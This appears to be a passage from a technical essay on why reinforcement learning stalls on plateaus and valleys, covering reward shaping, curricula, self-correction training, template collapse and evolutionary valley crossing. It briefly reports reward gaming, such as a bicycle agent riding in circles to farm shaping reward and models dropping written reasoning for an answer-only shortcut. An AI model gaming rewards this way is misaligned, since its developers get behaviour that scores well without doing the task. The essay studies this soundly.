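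The natural policy gradient, which TRPO and PPO build on, rescales each update according to how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. For softmax policies, this cancels both d(s) and π(a|s), so each parameter changes in proportion to the advantage alone. In the lever machine, the slope p(1 − p) becomes 1, and p climbs from 0.001 to 0.5 in 6.9 units instead of 1,013. This requires exact advantages, however, and a learner that estimates them from rollouts must first find a success, which still takes about 1/p attempts.

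A policy that starts with a reasonable success rate can also end up on a plateau. Schaul and colleagues used their two-situation example to describe ray interference, in which learning one part of a task makes the policy worse at another. If its success rate on the other part falls from 0.1 to 0.001, it then takes about a hundred times as long to recover.

When Schaul and colleagues increased the number of situations to eight, most runs learned the later ones one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. Mixing in 10% random actions can help, because the policy keeps collecting some data on actions it would otherwise avoid. They suspect that interference between skills causes some plateaus in Atari games such as Ms. Pac-Man, but they didn't test this. They suggest testing for interference in a real task by training a separate network on each part with the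 same fixed data. They also note that even complex tasks often show no plateaus.

### Rewarding progress

A designer can make rewards less sparse by rewarding partial progress. In the twenty-choice task, giving 1/20 for each correct choice, instead of 1 for all twenty, raises the initial slope for each parameter from 1/2,097,152 to 1/80. Each correct choice now earns reward regardless of the other nineteen. However, the new reward may favour a different policy. In one well-known case, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal received extra reward for progress towards it, and learned to ride in circles to collect that reward repeatedly.

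Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), a guess at how promising it is. Each step from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a rollout of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Riding in a circle therefore earns nothing extra when γ = 1. If the final state has zero potential, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and no policy can change that. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that rollouts of finite length need this condition on the final state. Every policy then keeps its rank, even if the potential is a poor guess. Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling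 the original reward, no other kind of addition is safe in every environment.

Because of the same cancellation, this shaping shifts all of J(θ) by a constant, so it can't remove a plateau. GRPO scores an answer by its total reward, so shaping would add the same amount to every answer in a group and change none of the advantages. Shaping can help algorithms that learn step by step from value estimates, because it gives them useful feedback before their first success. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that for several such algorithms, shaping leads to the same updates as starting with value estimates based on Φ. Shaping therefore helps if Φ is a good guess at the true values. A bad guess leaves the best policy unchanged but can mislead the learner for a long time.

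This may be why the gains in practice vary so much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping only slightly sped up learning on a humanoid robot, though it made learning less sensitive to the size of the extra rewards. *SLOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) learns the potential during training. A potential learned from rare successes can itself be almost flat, so the method estimates values optimistically by giving more weight to rare high returns. The paper reports better results than leading baselines on more than 30 tasks, but the method also uses demonstrations, which provide the early successes that a learner on a plateau lacks.

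A reward that makes J itself steeper, such as 1/20 for each correct choice, usually loses the guarantee. This is harmless in the twenty-choice task, because getting all twenty right still gives the highest return. Whether a reward is harmless is harder to check when a language model writes it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that two such systems, Eureka and Text2Reward, use general reward functions that the theorem doesn't cover, so a bad output from the language model can change which policy is best. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a bonus at every step can favour unnecessarily long rollouts. Giving a bonus only once per milestone avoids this, but can still change which rollouts score best.

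### Training from zero successes

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several remedies on a task that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could not solve at all at first. The model receives a list of connections that form a star, with branches running out from a centre, and must write out the path from the centre to a given tip. It earns a reward only if the whole path is correct. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes each.

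Plain training with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, failed as expected, because every answer in every group was wrong. Three methods designed for sparse rewards or better exploration also stayed at zero.

VinePPO scores each step of an answer by completing the answer several times from just before and just after the step, then comparing the success rates. Here every completion failed, so both rates and the score were zero, and the step rewards were in effect as sparse as the original reward.

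Progress Rewards uses a separate model, the prover, to complete the answers. Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard problems, and between 50% and 60% of steps received a nonzero score. The trained model still solved nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the model. A step that helps a capable prover may be useless to a model that can't continue from it.

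The last method rewards the model for getting at least one of several answers right, which should encourage variety. When failure is almost certain, its formula gives wrong answers very large negative weights, and the resulting updates again made the output degenerate. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model kept training stable, but the model learned nothing.

All four methods worked on stars with three branches of three nodes, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time. Faulty implementations are therefore unlikely to explain the failures on the hard version.

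Adding easier problems did work. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed the hard stars with an equal number that had five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the hard ones too, without any change to Dr. GRPO. They think it picked up reusable skills from the easier stars, such as following a branch to its tip and then backtracking. Arithmetic supports this, since a model that can trace any branch without error will guess the right one of ten 10% of the time, and about 41% of groups of five would then contain both right and wrong answers. One of the provers, trained only on the five-by-five stars, solved about 65% of the hard ones.

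Not all easy problems helped. When the easy stars had two branches of five nodes each, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. When they had five branches of two nodes each, it learned to look up a single connection. Both shortcuts earn full reward on the easy stars but fail on the hard ones, which made up half the mixture, so the average reward levelled off near 0.5. Mixing all four sizes worked, so a trainer may not need to know in advance which problems will help.

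Prakash and Buvanesh tested one small model on one artificial task, and they leave open whether the results carry over to mathematics or programming. They also chose not to use supervised training on worked solutions, an obvious remedy when such solutions exist. Still, the experiment bears on the dispute over whether reinforcement learning can give language models new abilities, because the final model solved problems that the original model apparently never solved.

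### When a curriculum helps

A curriculum replaces one long search with several short ones. In the twenty-choice task, a trainer could first start rollouts after nineteen correct choices, leaving one choice and p = 1/2. Once the policy has mastered that choice, rollouts can start after eighteen, and so on. If the policy learns each stage almost perfectly, every stage starts with a success rate near one half instead of one in a million. The starting point matters so much in the chain of Agarwal and colleagues for the same reason.

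For this to work, the policy must sometimes solve the easier problem, and what it learns there must raise its success rate on the next one. The two-branch stars met only the first condition. Choosing problems by how fast the policy is currently improving can also backfire. Schaul and colleagues warn that this strengthens ray interference, because the part of the task that is already improving gets even more of the training.

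### Why a plateau is not a valley

On a plateau, unlike in a valley, the return does not fall as the policy moves toward the goal. In the lever machine, the slope is positive at every θ, so an exact gradient never leads away from the goal. Where the return is completely flat, a policy can drift without lowering its return, much as a population can drift between equally fit genotypes.

The agent has to search for rewards, and each success takes about 1/p rollouts, where p is the probability that a rollout succeeds. Search can run in parallel, so a thousand machines can find the first success in about a thousandth of the time. Demonstrations, easier problems, exploration bonuses and archives of earlier attempts can reduce the number of rollouts needed by making promising behaviour easier to find.

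A small penalty can turn a plateau into a valley. Suppose each attempt at a distant goal carries a penalty of 0.01 and earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.001. Each attempt then loses 0.009 on average, so gradient ascent moves the policy towards making no attempts, even if practice would eventually have made them worthwhile.

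## When each step towards a better strategy lowers reward

A half-learned strategy can lower reward even when there is no explicit penalty for each attempt. A small example with two habits shows why this happens, and why the same rewards can give one policy a valley and another only a plateau.

### Two habits chosen separately

Suppose a rollout pays 0.5 if neither of two habits appears in it, 0.3 if only one does, and 1.0 if both do. This is reciprocal sign epistasis with habits in place of genes. The policy decides on each habit separately, with the same probability p. Neither appears with probability (1 − p)², exactly one with 2p(1 − p), and both with p², so the expected return is

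J = 0.5(1 − p)² + 0.6p(1 − p) + p² = 0.5 − 0.4p + 0.9p².

J is lowest at p = 0.222, where it is about 0.456, and it doesn't return to 0.5 until p = 0.444. Policies that start at p = 0.20 and p = 0.25 have initial returns of 0.4560 and 0.4563. Just reducing the standard error to the size of that difference would take more than 300,000 rollouts of each policy. Yet exact gradient ascent takes the first policy to p = 0, where the return is 0.5, and the second to p = 1, where it is 1.0.

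Giving each habit its own probability doesn't open a way round. With probabilities p₁ and p₂, one can write the return as

J = 0.456 + 0.9(p₁ − 2/9)(p₂ − 2/9).

Both probabilities start below 2/9 and must end above it. When either one reaches 2/9, the product is zero and J is 0.456, whatever the other is. Every route therefore passes through this low return, so this is a true valley, 0.044 deep.

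### The same habits chosen together

Now let the policy choose among the combinations directly. If q₀, q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of neither habit, exactly one and both, then

J = 0.5q₀ + 0.3q₁ + 1.0q₂.

The return J is now linear in the probabilities, so moving probability directly from "neither" to "both" raises J steadily, without crossing a valley.

A plateau remains. If a softmax policy mixes only "neither" and "both", q₂ grows just as p did in the lever machine, so the climb to 0.5 again takes 1,013 units of time from 0.001, but only about 30 from 0.04. The climb can take longer if single habits are still common. Starting from the behaviour of two separate habits with p = 0.01, training mostly moves probability from single habits to "neither", and the best pair at first becomes rarer than its initial 0.0001, even though the return rises throughout.

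The two versions have the same rewards and differ only in how the policy links the choices, so one can't tell from the task and its reward alone whether there is a valley.

### Trying before it pays

A language model is closer to the second version, because it writes later tokens with the earlier ones in view. The probability of the second habit can depend on whether the first is already there. Let a be the probability of the first habit, and b the probability of the second once the first is present. If the second never appears alone, the return is

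J = 0.5 + a(0.7b − 0.2).

Raising b while a stays fixed, and then raising a, avoids any loss of reward. But gradient ascent changes both at once. While b is below 2/7 (about 0.286), the first habit reduces reward overall, so a falls. The slope for b is proportional to a, so the policy also learns the second habit more slowly as it uses the first less.

The outcome depends on the starting value of b. Suppose a starts at 0.5 and each probability has its own parameter, as in the lever machine. If b starts at 0.1, a falls to about 0.35 and then recovers. If b starts at 0.02, a falls to about 0.00002 before it starts to rise. With exact gradients, the return never falls in either case. But when a is as low as 0.00002, a policy that learns from samples would in practice have stopped taking the action that a controls, so it is on a plateau rather than in a valley.

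*Pixel Reasoner* (2025) describes much the same problem in models that can inspect an image with visual operations or reason about it in text alone. Early attempts at visual operations often fail and draw negative feedback, so the model stops using them before it learns to use them well. The paper calls this a "learning trap" and counters it with a reward bonus for attempting the operations.

Evidence that a real case is a valley should show both that reward falls along the intermediate steps and that training with the same reward succeeds when it starts beyond them. The second observation is not enough alone, because starting beyond a plateau also helps.

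### Learning to correct an answer

Self-correction is a good candidate for this pattern, because a bad revision can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt each mathematics problem twice, without telling it whether its first answer was right. It got 52.6% right on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second. The revisions corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems and replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8%.

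The researchers then trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not improve, and before long the model rarely changed its answer. Like the policy at p = 0.20 in the example, the base model starts in the dip, and training moves it out on the near side, away from the better strategy.

Kumar and colleagues explain the collapse differently. They argue that a model can do equally well on the training problems by correcting its first answer or by giving the best possible first answer and leaving it alone, but that only correcting carries over to new problems. If the two strategies really earn the same training reward, there is no higher peak to reach, and the problem is that the reward doesn't favour the strategy the researchers want.

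Their method, SCoRe, nearly tests the effect of starting beyond the dip. Its first stage trains the second attempt while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to the base model's. This resembles raising b while holding a constant. Its second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two attempts and α is a positive constant. The table shows accuracy on 500 test problems.

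| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| Single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |

The last row matters most because the model still corrected itself when training continued with the plain reward from the special starting point. But the run without that start did almost as well, and the difference between gains of 4.4 and 2.2 points is only 11 problems. That run had the bonus, which changes the landscape, so it doesn't rule out a valley under the plain reward. A cleaner test would be to continue training the finished SCoRe model with the plain reward to check whether the corrections last. The test would also need to measure the training reward at several intermediate levels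 of revising skill.

*MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write code that redraws a chart, uses a similar order. It first trains only the second draft, starting from a shared first draft, and then trains both. First drafts improved even in the first stage, so the two skills evidently overlap, and improving one need not make the other worse.

*PAG* (2025) attributes the collapse to forcing the model to make a second attempt every time. In its method, the model first judges its own answer and revises only if it finds the answer wrong. The paper reports that this makes the two stages unnecessary, which is plausible given the figures for Gemini. If Gemini had judged its answers perfectly, the same revisions would have raised its accuracy from 52.6% to 57.2%. Real judgements are worse, but the loss clearly depends on whether the policy can limit its revisions to wrong answers.

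Models can also fail to correct themselves for reasons unrelated to a dip in reward. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) looked at models trained on single attempts and then asked to try again. In a model with 32 billion weights, the share of effective answers, roughly those that don't repeat an earlier one, fell from 78.0% to 65.7% after training. Single-attempt training never rewards revision, so it does nothing to maintain the habit.

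*Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that GRPO failed to produce self-correction in Korean in models that reasoned poorly in that language. It tested each model on problems the model had first got wrong, 100 from each of two mathematics sets. A plateau is a more likely cause than a valley, because a weak model seldom finds a successful correction to reinforce, but a failed run alone can't show which one caused the failure.

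### The Echo Trap

Agents that act over several turns can lose skills during training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small language models on simple games. One was Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Another was a "bandit", a choice between two options whose names hint at their risk. In both games the success rate rose and then collapsed. Early in training, the models reasoned about the bandit options' names in varied ways, but later they repeated fixed phrases. The researchers named this the Echo Trap, in which training reinforces phrases that happened to earn reward until the model writes little else.

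The spread of rewards usually shrank before the average fell. In a PPO run on Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the standard deviation of rewards dropped sharply at step 40, and the average collapsed around step 90, just as the gradient spiked. On the bandit, the spread was smallest near step 70, the reward peaked near step 120, and the gradient spiked at step 170. After such a spike, even small updates could change the loss drastically, and recovery was unlikely.

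If a valley were the problem, the agents would have stayed on a lower peak and kept their reward, because every small step away from a peak lowers reward. These agents lost reward, so their updates must have moved them downhill, which noise, a cliff or a mismatched surrogate can cause. The good policies from before the collapse were also already on the better side of any supposed valley, and ordinary training did not keep them there.

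Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, propose an explanation based on noise. The training objective contains more than the reward. It usually also has a penalty for moving away from a reference model and a bonus for entropy. If g(x) is the part of the gradient that comes from the reward on prompt x, then

‖g(x)‖ ≤ C × √Var(R | x),

where Var(R | x) is the variance of the reward among rollouts for that prompt and C is a constant. In nearly unanimous groups, the other terms therefore dominate the update. Those terms pull on every prompt in the same way, so they wear away the differences between the model's responses to different prompts.

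To check this, the researchers sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance. The reward gradient grew with each step up in variance, while the gradient from the penalty and bonus stayed flat. They describe the lowest-variance group inconsistently. According to the text, its reward gradient nearly vanishes, but according to a figure caption, the gradient is substantial and carries almost no useful signal. Under either description, updates from these prompts are mostly noise.

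They call this "template collapse". The reasoning still varies in wording but no longer depends on the prompt, so measures of entropy don't detect it. They test for it by finding which of, say, 64 prompts makes a given piece of reasoning most probable. If the reasoning is pure boilerplate, this method picks the right prompt 1.6% of the time, which is chance. A related score had a modest correlation of 0.39 with final performance, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. Template collapse isn't quite the same as the Echo Trap, in which the wording itself becomes repetitive, but low reward variance accompanies both.

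The remedy is consistent with noise as the cause of the collapse. In the 2025 Frozen Lake experiments, training used only the prompts with the most variable rewards. Keeping 75% of the rollouts extended stable PPO training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. The filter also changes which prompts the model trains on, so these results don't isolate the effect of noise. To argue for a valley instead, researchers would have to find a better policy that ordinary training can maintain, and show that reward falls on every route tried from the repetitive policy to the better one.

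The average length of the reasoning also fell over 200 steps in these runs, from 307 to 90 tokens in Sokoban and from 66 to 18 on the bandit. The shorter reasoning did little harm in Sokoban, because a model trained without any reasoning succeeded 20.7% of the time, against 21.5% with it. Reasoning helped more on the bandit, where training with it gave 100% success and training without it gave 81%. It still shrank there, presumably because a short version was enough.

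### Answers that shorten and then lengthen

In some runs, responses shorten early in training and grow again later. Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025) reproduced this in *How LLMs Learn to Reason* with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The length of its correct answers formed a V over training, but the reward rose quickly at first and then more slowly, so the V does not correspond to a valley in return.

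Hu and colleagues explain the V with a toy model that treats reasoning as a walk from a question to an answer through a fixed random network of concepts. Training adjusts the probability of each step. At first the model finds short, separate routes for individual problems, which the researchers call "skill islands". Later the islands join into one large web. Each concept has only about two strong links on average, so there are few shortcuts and the routes get longer.

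The toy model reproduces both curves, but other mechanisms could produce them too. The researchers haven't mapped such a web inside the language model, and they describe doing so as a long-term goal.

Around the turn of the V, Hu and colleagues did see accuracy fall on some problems while it rose on others. The return on a problem where accuracy fell, taken alone, therefore dips, much as in ray interference, although the average over all problems keeps rising. They paused reinforcement learning at this point and briefly trained the model on correct solutions to problems it almost never solved. The resumed run did better than an uninterrupted run on both training problems and new problems. Correct solutions would help just as well on a plateau, so the gain doesn't show that the model had been in a valley.

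Other experiments make length look like a by-product of the task and the reward:

- *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) trained the same vision-language model on different data. Its responses collapsed in length on one set of problems and grew when a harder mathematics set was added.
- In *GeometryZero* (2025), the responses of models with 7 billion weights lengthened, shortened and lengthened again. With 1.5 billion weights and GRPO the last phase never came, though it did with the paper's own algorithm.
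- In *STAR-R1* (2025), a model that compares two images first dropped wordy descriptions and then learned to check every object in turn, which took more text.
- A model in *Logic-RL* (2025) improved clearly in reward and accuracy while its responses became slightly shorter.
- *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) found that rewarding only the answer quickly shortened responses, while an added format reward kept them long. Accuracy ended up about the same.

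For there to be a valley, the reward itself would have to fall and then rise as answers get longer. To test this, a researcher could take the model at the bottom of the V, make it write somewhat longer answers and then much longer ones, and measure the reward each time. It would be strong evidence of a valley if only the much longer answers earned more reward and the model kept writing them when training continued from there.

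### When models stop writing out their reasoning

Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied such a shortcut in *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance*. Reasoning models are usually trained with a strict format rule that requires them to write their thoughts between one pair of tags and their answer between another. The researchers compared this with a looser rule that also accepted responses with answer tags only. They report that every run under the looser rule ended with answer-only responses. Across six models and four sets of problems, accuracy was higher under the strict rule in 21 of 24 comparisons, though sometimes only narrowly. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, for example, Gemma-3 12B scored 94.6% with the strict rule and 86.4% with the loose one.

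The answer-only shortcut is easier to learn than reasoning, but the reward doesn't seem to favor it once both are learned. The loose rule gives 3 points for any accepted format and −4 otherwise, so an answer-only response can earn the full format reward. A separate correctness reward gives 3 points for a right answer and −5 for a wrong one. If the GSM8K accuracies also held in training and every response had a valid format, the reasoning policy would earn 5.57 points on average and the answer-only policy 4.91.

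Training might still discourage reasoning if the reasoning format is harder to get right. A format error loses 7 points, while reasoning gains only 0.66. If the format error rate is more than about 9 percentage points higher for responses with thinking tags than for answer-only ones, the responses with tags earn less on average. Reasoning would then be like the first habit in the sequential example, which lowers reward until the model has mastered the second. This is a conjecture, because Sanyal and colleagues don't report how often each kind of response broke the format.

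The accuracy gap may also be partly due to the prompts, which differed between the two groups of models. The strict prompt told the model to think first, while the loose one let it think if it was "not comfortable answering". Prompt and reward changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The answer-only model also didn't always stop reasoning. In two of the paper's three sample responses, it works through the problem inside the answer tags, and in the third it writes only a number.

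Another experiment used three formats. The easy one required a boxed answer, the medium one also required answer tags around it, and the hard one added thinking tags. According to the paper's introduction, the models never learned the hard format, but the results section describes its reward rising last. When the hard format was worth four times as much as the easy one, the medium and hard rewards rose almost together, after the first 150 to 200 steps.

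The order itself is weak evidence for a preference, because every response that satisfies the hard format also satisfies the other two. With equal rewards, the curve for the easy format can therefore never lie below the curve for the hard one. The rewards also add up, so each step from easy to hard earns more, whereas crossing a valley requires steps that lower reward.

Sanyal and colleagues then made the formats mutually exclusive and gave each the same reward. All runs settled on the easy format, even though the prompt told the models to think first. But with equal rewards, there is no better peak to miss, and the format the model produces most often at the start has the strongest gradient. The easy format also requires only a boxed answer at the end, so a model could reason at length and still satisfy it.

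They tested weak and strong penalties for leaving the base model. With a weak penalty, the model found the short format and its reward rose, while with a strong one its reward stayed lower. In one long run, the reward surged and the responses shortened at around step 600, as the policy moved sharply away from the base model. This suggests that reward rises on the way from the base model to the short format, and nothing in the description points to a dip in between.

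Training sometimes favours the longer format. When *ARM* (2025) gave models a choice of reasoning formats and rewarded only accuracy, GRPO pushed them towards long chains of thought, the most accurate format. This is hard to reconcile with a general preference for the simplest response, and it suggests that the outcome depends on which format receives more reward while the model is still learning.

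Sanyal and colleagues could learn a good deal about their case by continuing to train a model that has already mastered the strict format, this time with the loose reward and the loose prompt. If it keeps its thinking tags and gets more reward than the answer-only model, a valley or a plateau had kept the other models from reaching that strategy, and the average reward of half-learned reasoning would show which. If it drops the tags without losing reward, the loose reward had favored the shortcut from the start.

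## How evolution and reinforcement learning cross valleys

A population on a low fitness peak can cross a valley by chance, because selection takes time to remove harmful mutants and new ones keep arising. Biologists can calculate how long the crossing takes, and some of the same mathematics applies to a policy in training.

### Two routes across

The simplest model has N asexual organisms with fitness 1. A first mutation arises at rate μ₀ per organism per generation and lowers fitness to 1 − δ. A second mutation arises in carriers of the first at rate μ₁ and raises fitness to 1 + s.

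On one route, the harmful mutation spreads to the whole population by luck, and the second mutation arises later. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, give the chance that a single new mutant spreads this far as

(e^δ − 1) / (e^(Nδ) − 1).

With δ = 0.05, this is about 1 in 2,900 in a population of 100 and practically zero in a population of 10,000.

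On the other route, the second mutation arises while carriers of the first are still rare. The population as a whole never enters the valley, because only a few of its members are there at any time. Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2004), in *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics*, studied this process in the evolution of cancer, and it is now known as stochastic tunnelling. Its rate per generation is

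Nμ₀p₁, with p₁ = (−δ + √(δ² + 4μ₁s)) / 2.

Here Nμ₀ is the number of new first mutants per generation, and p₁ is the chance that one of them founds a successful line. Weissman and colleagues derived this version, and the formula of Iwasa and colleagues agrees with it when δ and μ₁s are small.

If the intermediate is harmless, a new line of mutants has a chance of about 1/T of lasting T generations. A line that lasts that long has about T members for about T generations, and so about T² opportunities for a second mutation. Each opportunity produces a lasting double mutant with probability μ₁s, since a beneficial mutant escapes early extinction with a probability of only about s. A line is therefore likely to succeed once T reaches 1/√(μ₁s), and its chance of lasting that long is √(μ₁s), so p₁ is about √(μ₁s). If the intermediate is harmful, its line rarely grows beyond 1/δ members, and p₁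 falls to about μ₁s/δ when δ is well above 2√(μ₁s).

The formula holds only if Nμ₀ is well below 1, so that successful lines do not compete. N must also be large enough to make tunnelling more likely than the first route. A population well above 1/√(μ₁s) is always large enough, and a smaller one is enough if the intermediate is harmful. The benefit s must be well above 1/N and well below 1. The model ignores back mutations and sex. *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations* (Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, 2010) explains that recombination can help by bringing together two mutations from different individuals, but can also hinder by separating them again.

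Weissman and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with 500 runs per setting. One series had N = 100,000, μ₀ = 10⁻⁶, μ₁ = 4 × 10⁻⁵ and s = 0.1. For these values, the formula predicts a wait of about 5,000 generations if the intermediate is harmless and about 50,000 if it lowers fitness by 2% (δ = 0.02). The simulations agreed closely with the theory across the range of δ tested.

Wright's two-gene valley, in the earlier example, is deeper, with δ and s both equal to 0.05. With the same population and mutation rates, tunnelling would take about 250,000 generations. Splitting the population into isolated groups, as Wright proposed, is faster. With 1,000 groups of 100, the harmful mutation takes over one group after about 29,000 generations, and the second mutation follows about 2,500 generations later. The better type must then spread to the other groups. The groups must be very small,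 however. In groups of 300, a takeover is so unlikely that tunnelling is faster.

A population may also take an ordinary uphill mutation instead of crossing a valley. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* models populations that can evolve either a small immediate gain or a larger one on the far side of a valley. Populations of intermediate size are the most likely to take the immediate gain. Smaller ones more often cross the valley by drift, and larger ones by tunneling.

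### Noise as a way across

Chance can shift a whole policy trained on small batches, somewhat as it can shift a whole small population. In the two-habit example, exact gradient ascent started at p = 0.20, just below the turning point at p = 0.222, and led to the worse peak. Suppose the learner estimates the gradient from 16 rollouts, with the average return as a baseline and a step size of 1. The noise in each update is then about seven times the true slope. By a rough calculation that treats training as a random walk with drift, about one run in five would cross the turning point and learn both habits. With 1,600 rollouts per update, almost none would.

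Noise is a poor way to cross a wide valley, though. It also moves policies the wrong way, so the same small batches would sometimes send a run that starts at p = 0.25 back to the worse peak.

Tunnelling also has a parallel in reinforcement learning. In the example where the second habit depends on the first, a policy can slowly improve the second habit in the few rollouts that still use the first, while lowering the average return only slightly.

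### Strategies that compete like organisms

The link with evolution becomes exact for a policy that is simply a table of complete strategies. Strategy i has a parameter θ_i, a softmax probability π_i and an expected return r_i, and the expected return of the policy is J = Σπ_i r_i. When the parameters change, softmax gives

dπ_i/dt = π_i (dθ_i/dt − Σ_j π_j dθ_j/dt).

The natural policy gradient changes each parameter in proportion to its strategy's advantage, r_i − J. The average advantage is zero, so the sum disappears and

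dπ_i/dt = π_i (r_i − J).

The replicator equation from biology describes a population in which each type grows or shrinks according to how far its fitness is above or below the average. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the matching rule for training a policy in discrete steps. Each update multiplies an action's probability by exp(ηQ), where η is the step size and Q is the expected return after that action, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

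*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that the ordinary policy gradient contains an extra factor of π_i, which slows the growth of rare strategies. Suppose a common strategy earns 0.5 and a rare one earns 1.0. The table shows how long the rare one takes to reach a probability of one half, given exact returns.

| Initial probability | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
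|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 14 units of time | 1,013 units |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 28 units | about 1,000,000 units |

Under the replicator equation, a strategy that is a thousand times rarer takes only twice as long to spread. As with the two habits chosen together, there is no valley to cross. But a learner that relies on rollouts needs about 1/π_i rollouts to sample the strategy once, so in the second row the strategy takes far longer to find than to spread.

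Hennes and colleagues demonstrate the effect of the extra factor in a game where the player doesn't have to search for strategies, because it learns what every action would have earned. The player wins a round by showing the same side of a coin as an opponent, who shows heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. The ordinary gradient makes tails so improbable in the first part that the player switches to tails too slowly in the second. When the researchers added a third action that always loses, the gap between the player's total reward and the reward for always playing tails grew in proportion to the length of the game. With Hedge, an algorithm that follows the replicator equation in discrete steps, the gap stayed constant.

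Language models can be built to behave like such a table. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a billion weights to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly when the question was labeled A and refused when it was labeled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. At first the model chose each name about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name, and the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. In preliminary tests with randomly sampled answers, its accuracy on A questions doubled from 30% to 60%, as expected if training had only changed how often each character appeared.

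Both gradients predict that Alice wins, so this experiment can't show which equation better describes the speed of the change. The researchers also prove that, under the ordinary gradient, when two strategies are equally good, the one that starts out more common gains on the other.

### Where the comparison fails

Selection acts on whole organisms, while a gradient has a separate component for every weight. In the twenty-choice task with partial rewards, the policy can use one batch of rollouts to adjust all twenty parameters together. An asexual population has to accumulate the same changes one after another in a single line of descent. The difference is smaller for GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage and so needs many answers to separate useful steps from incidental ones.

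A pretrained language model can also propose many coordinated changes at once. In the model of Weissman and colleagues, each further harmful step in a valley multiplies the chance of success by about μ/δ. With μ = 4 × 10⁻⁵ and δ = 0.05, one more step makes the wait 1,250 times longer. A language model's chance of success doesn't have to fall this much with every step. If a solution opens with a plan to work backwards from the answer, the later steps tend to follow that plan, so the whole strategy may be almost as probable as its opening sentence.

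Mutations that arrive in bursts are a weak biological counterpart, because they don't tend to fit together the way a language model's changes do. *Punctuated mutagenesis promotes multi-step evolutionary adaptation in human cancers* compares a steady mutation rate with one that is k times higher for 1/k of the time. The average rate is the same, but when mutations are rare, an adaptation that needs n + 1 of them happens about kⁿ times as often with bursts. For example, bursts at ten times the steady rate would make a two-step adaptation happen about ten times as often.

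The replicator equation also gives every strategy its own parameter, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. Improving one strategy can therefore damage another, as in ray interference. When the model learned to answer as Alice, its accuracy on B questions fell to zero, even though they were the same questions with a different label and none of them appeared in that stage of training. A policy can only keep a rare strategy by continuing to give it some probability, while a population can keep a rare type in a few individuals.

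### Ways to widen the search

An entropy bonus can remove a valley as well as smooth a landscape. In the example with two habits chosen separately, suppose the objective adds τ times the entropy of each choice. With τ = 0.04, a policy that starts below about p = 0.14 still gets stuck at p = 0.008. With τ = 0.06, the valley is gone and every starting point leads to a p above 0.999. The bonus works here because it rewards variety in the choices that determine the return.

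In a language model, an entropy bonus applies to every token, and much of the variety it adds may be in wording. *ReLaX* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead measures variety in the network's hidden states. It fits a linear map to how these states change from step to step, then measures how much the map's eigenvalues, which describe growth, decay and oscillation, differ in size. Similar sizes indicate rigid, repetitive computation. *ReLaX* rewards a wider spread, but only on answers with a positive advantage.

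Under ordinary GRPO, both the entropy and this internal variety fell sharply within the first 50 steps on tasks with images. With the new method, a model with 7 billion weights averaged 53.2% on seven benchmarks, 5.3 points above its base model but only 0.7 above the best earlier model of that size. In text-only mathematics, the new method beat its strongest competitor by 4.3 points on one base model and 6.3 on another. These scores suggest that the method helps training, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether it led to new strategies.

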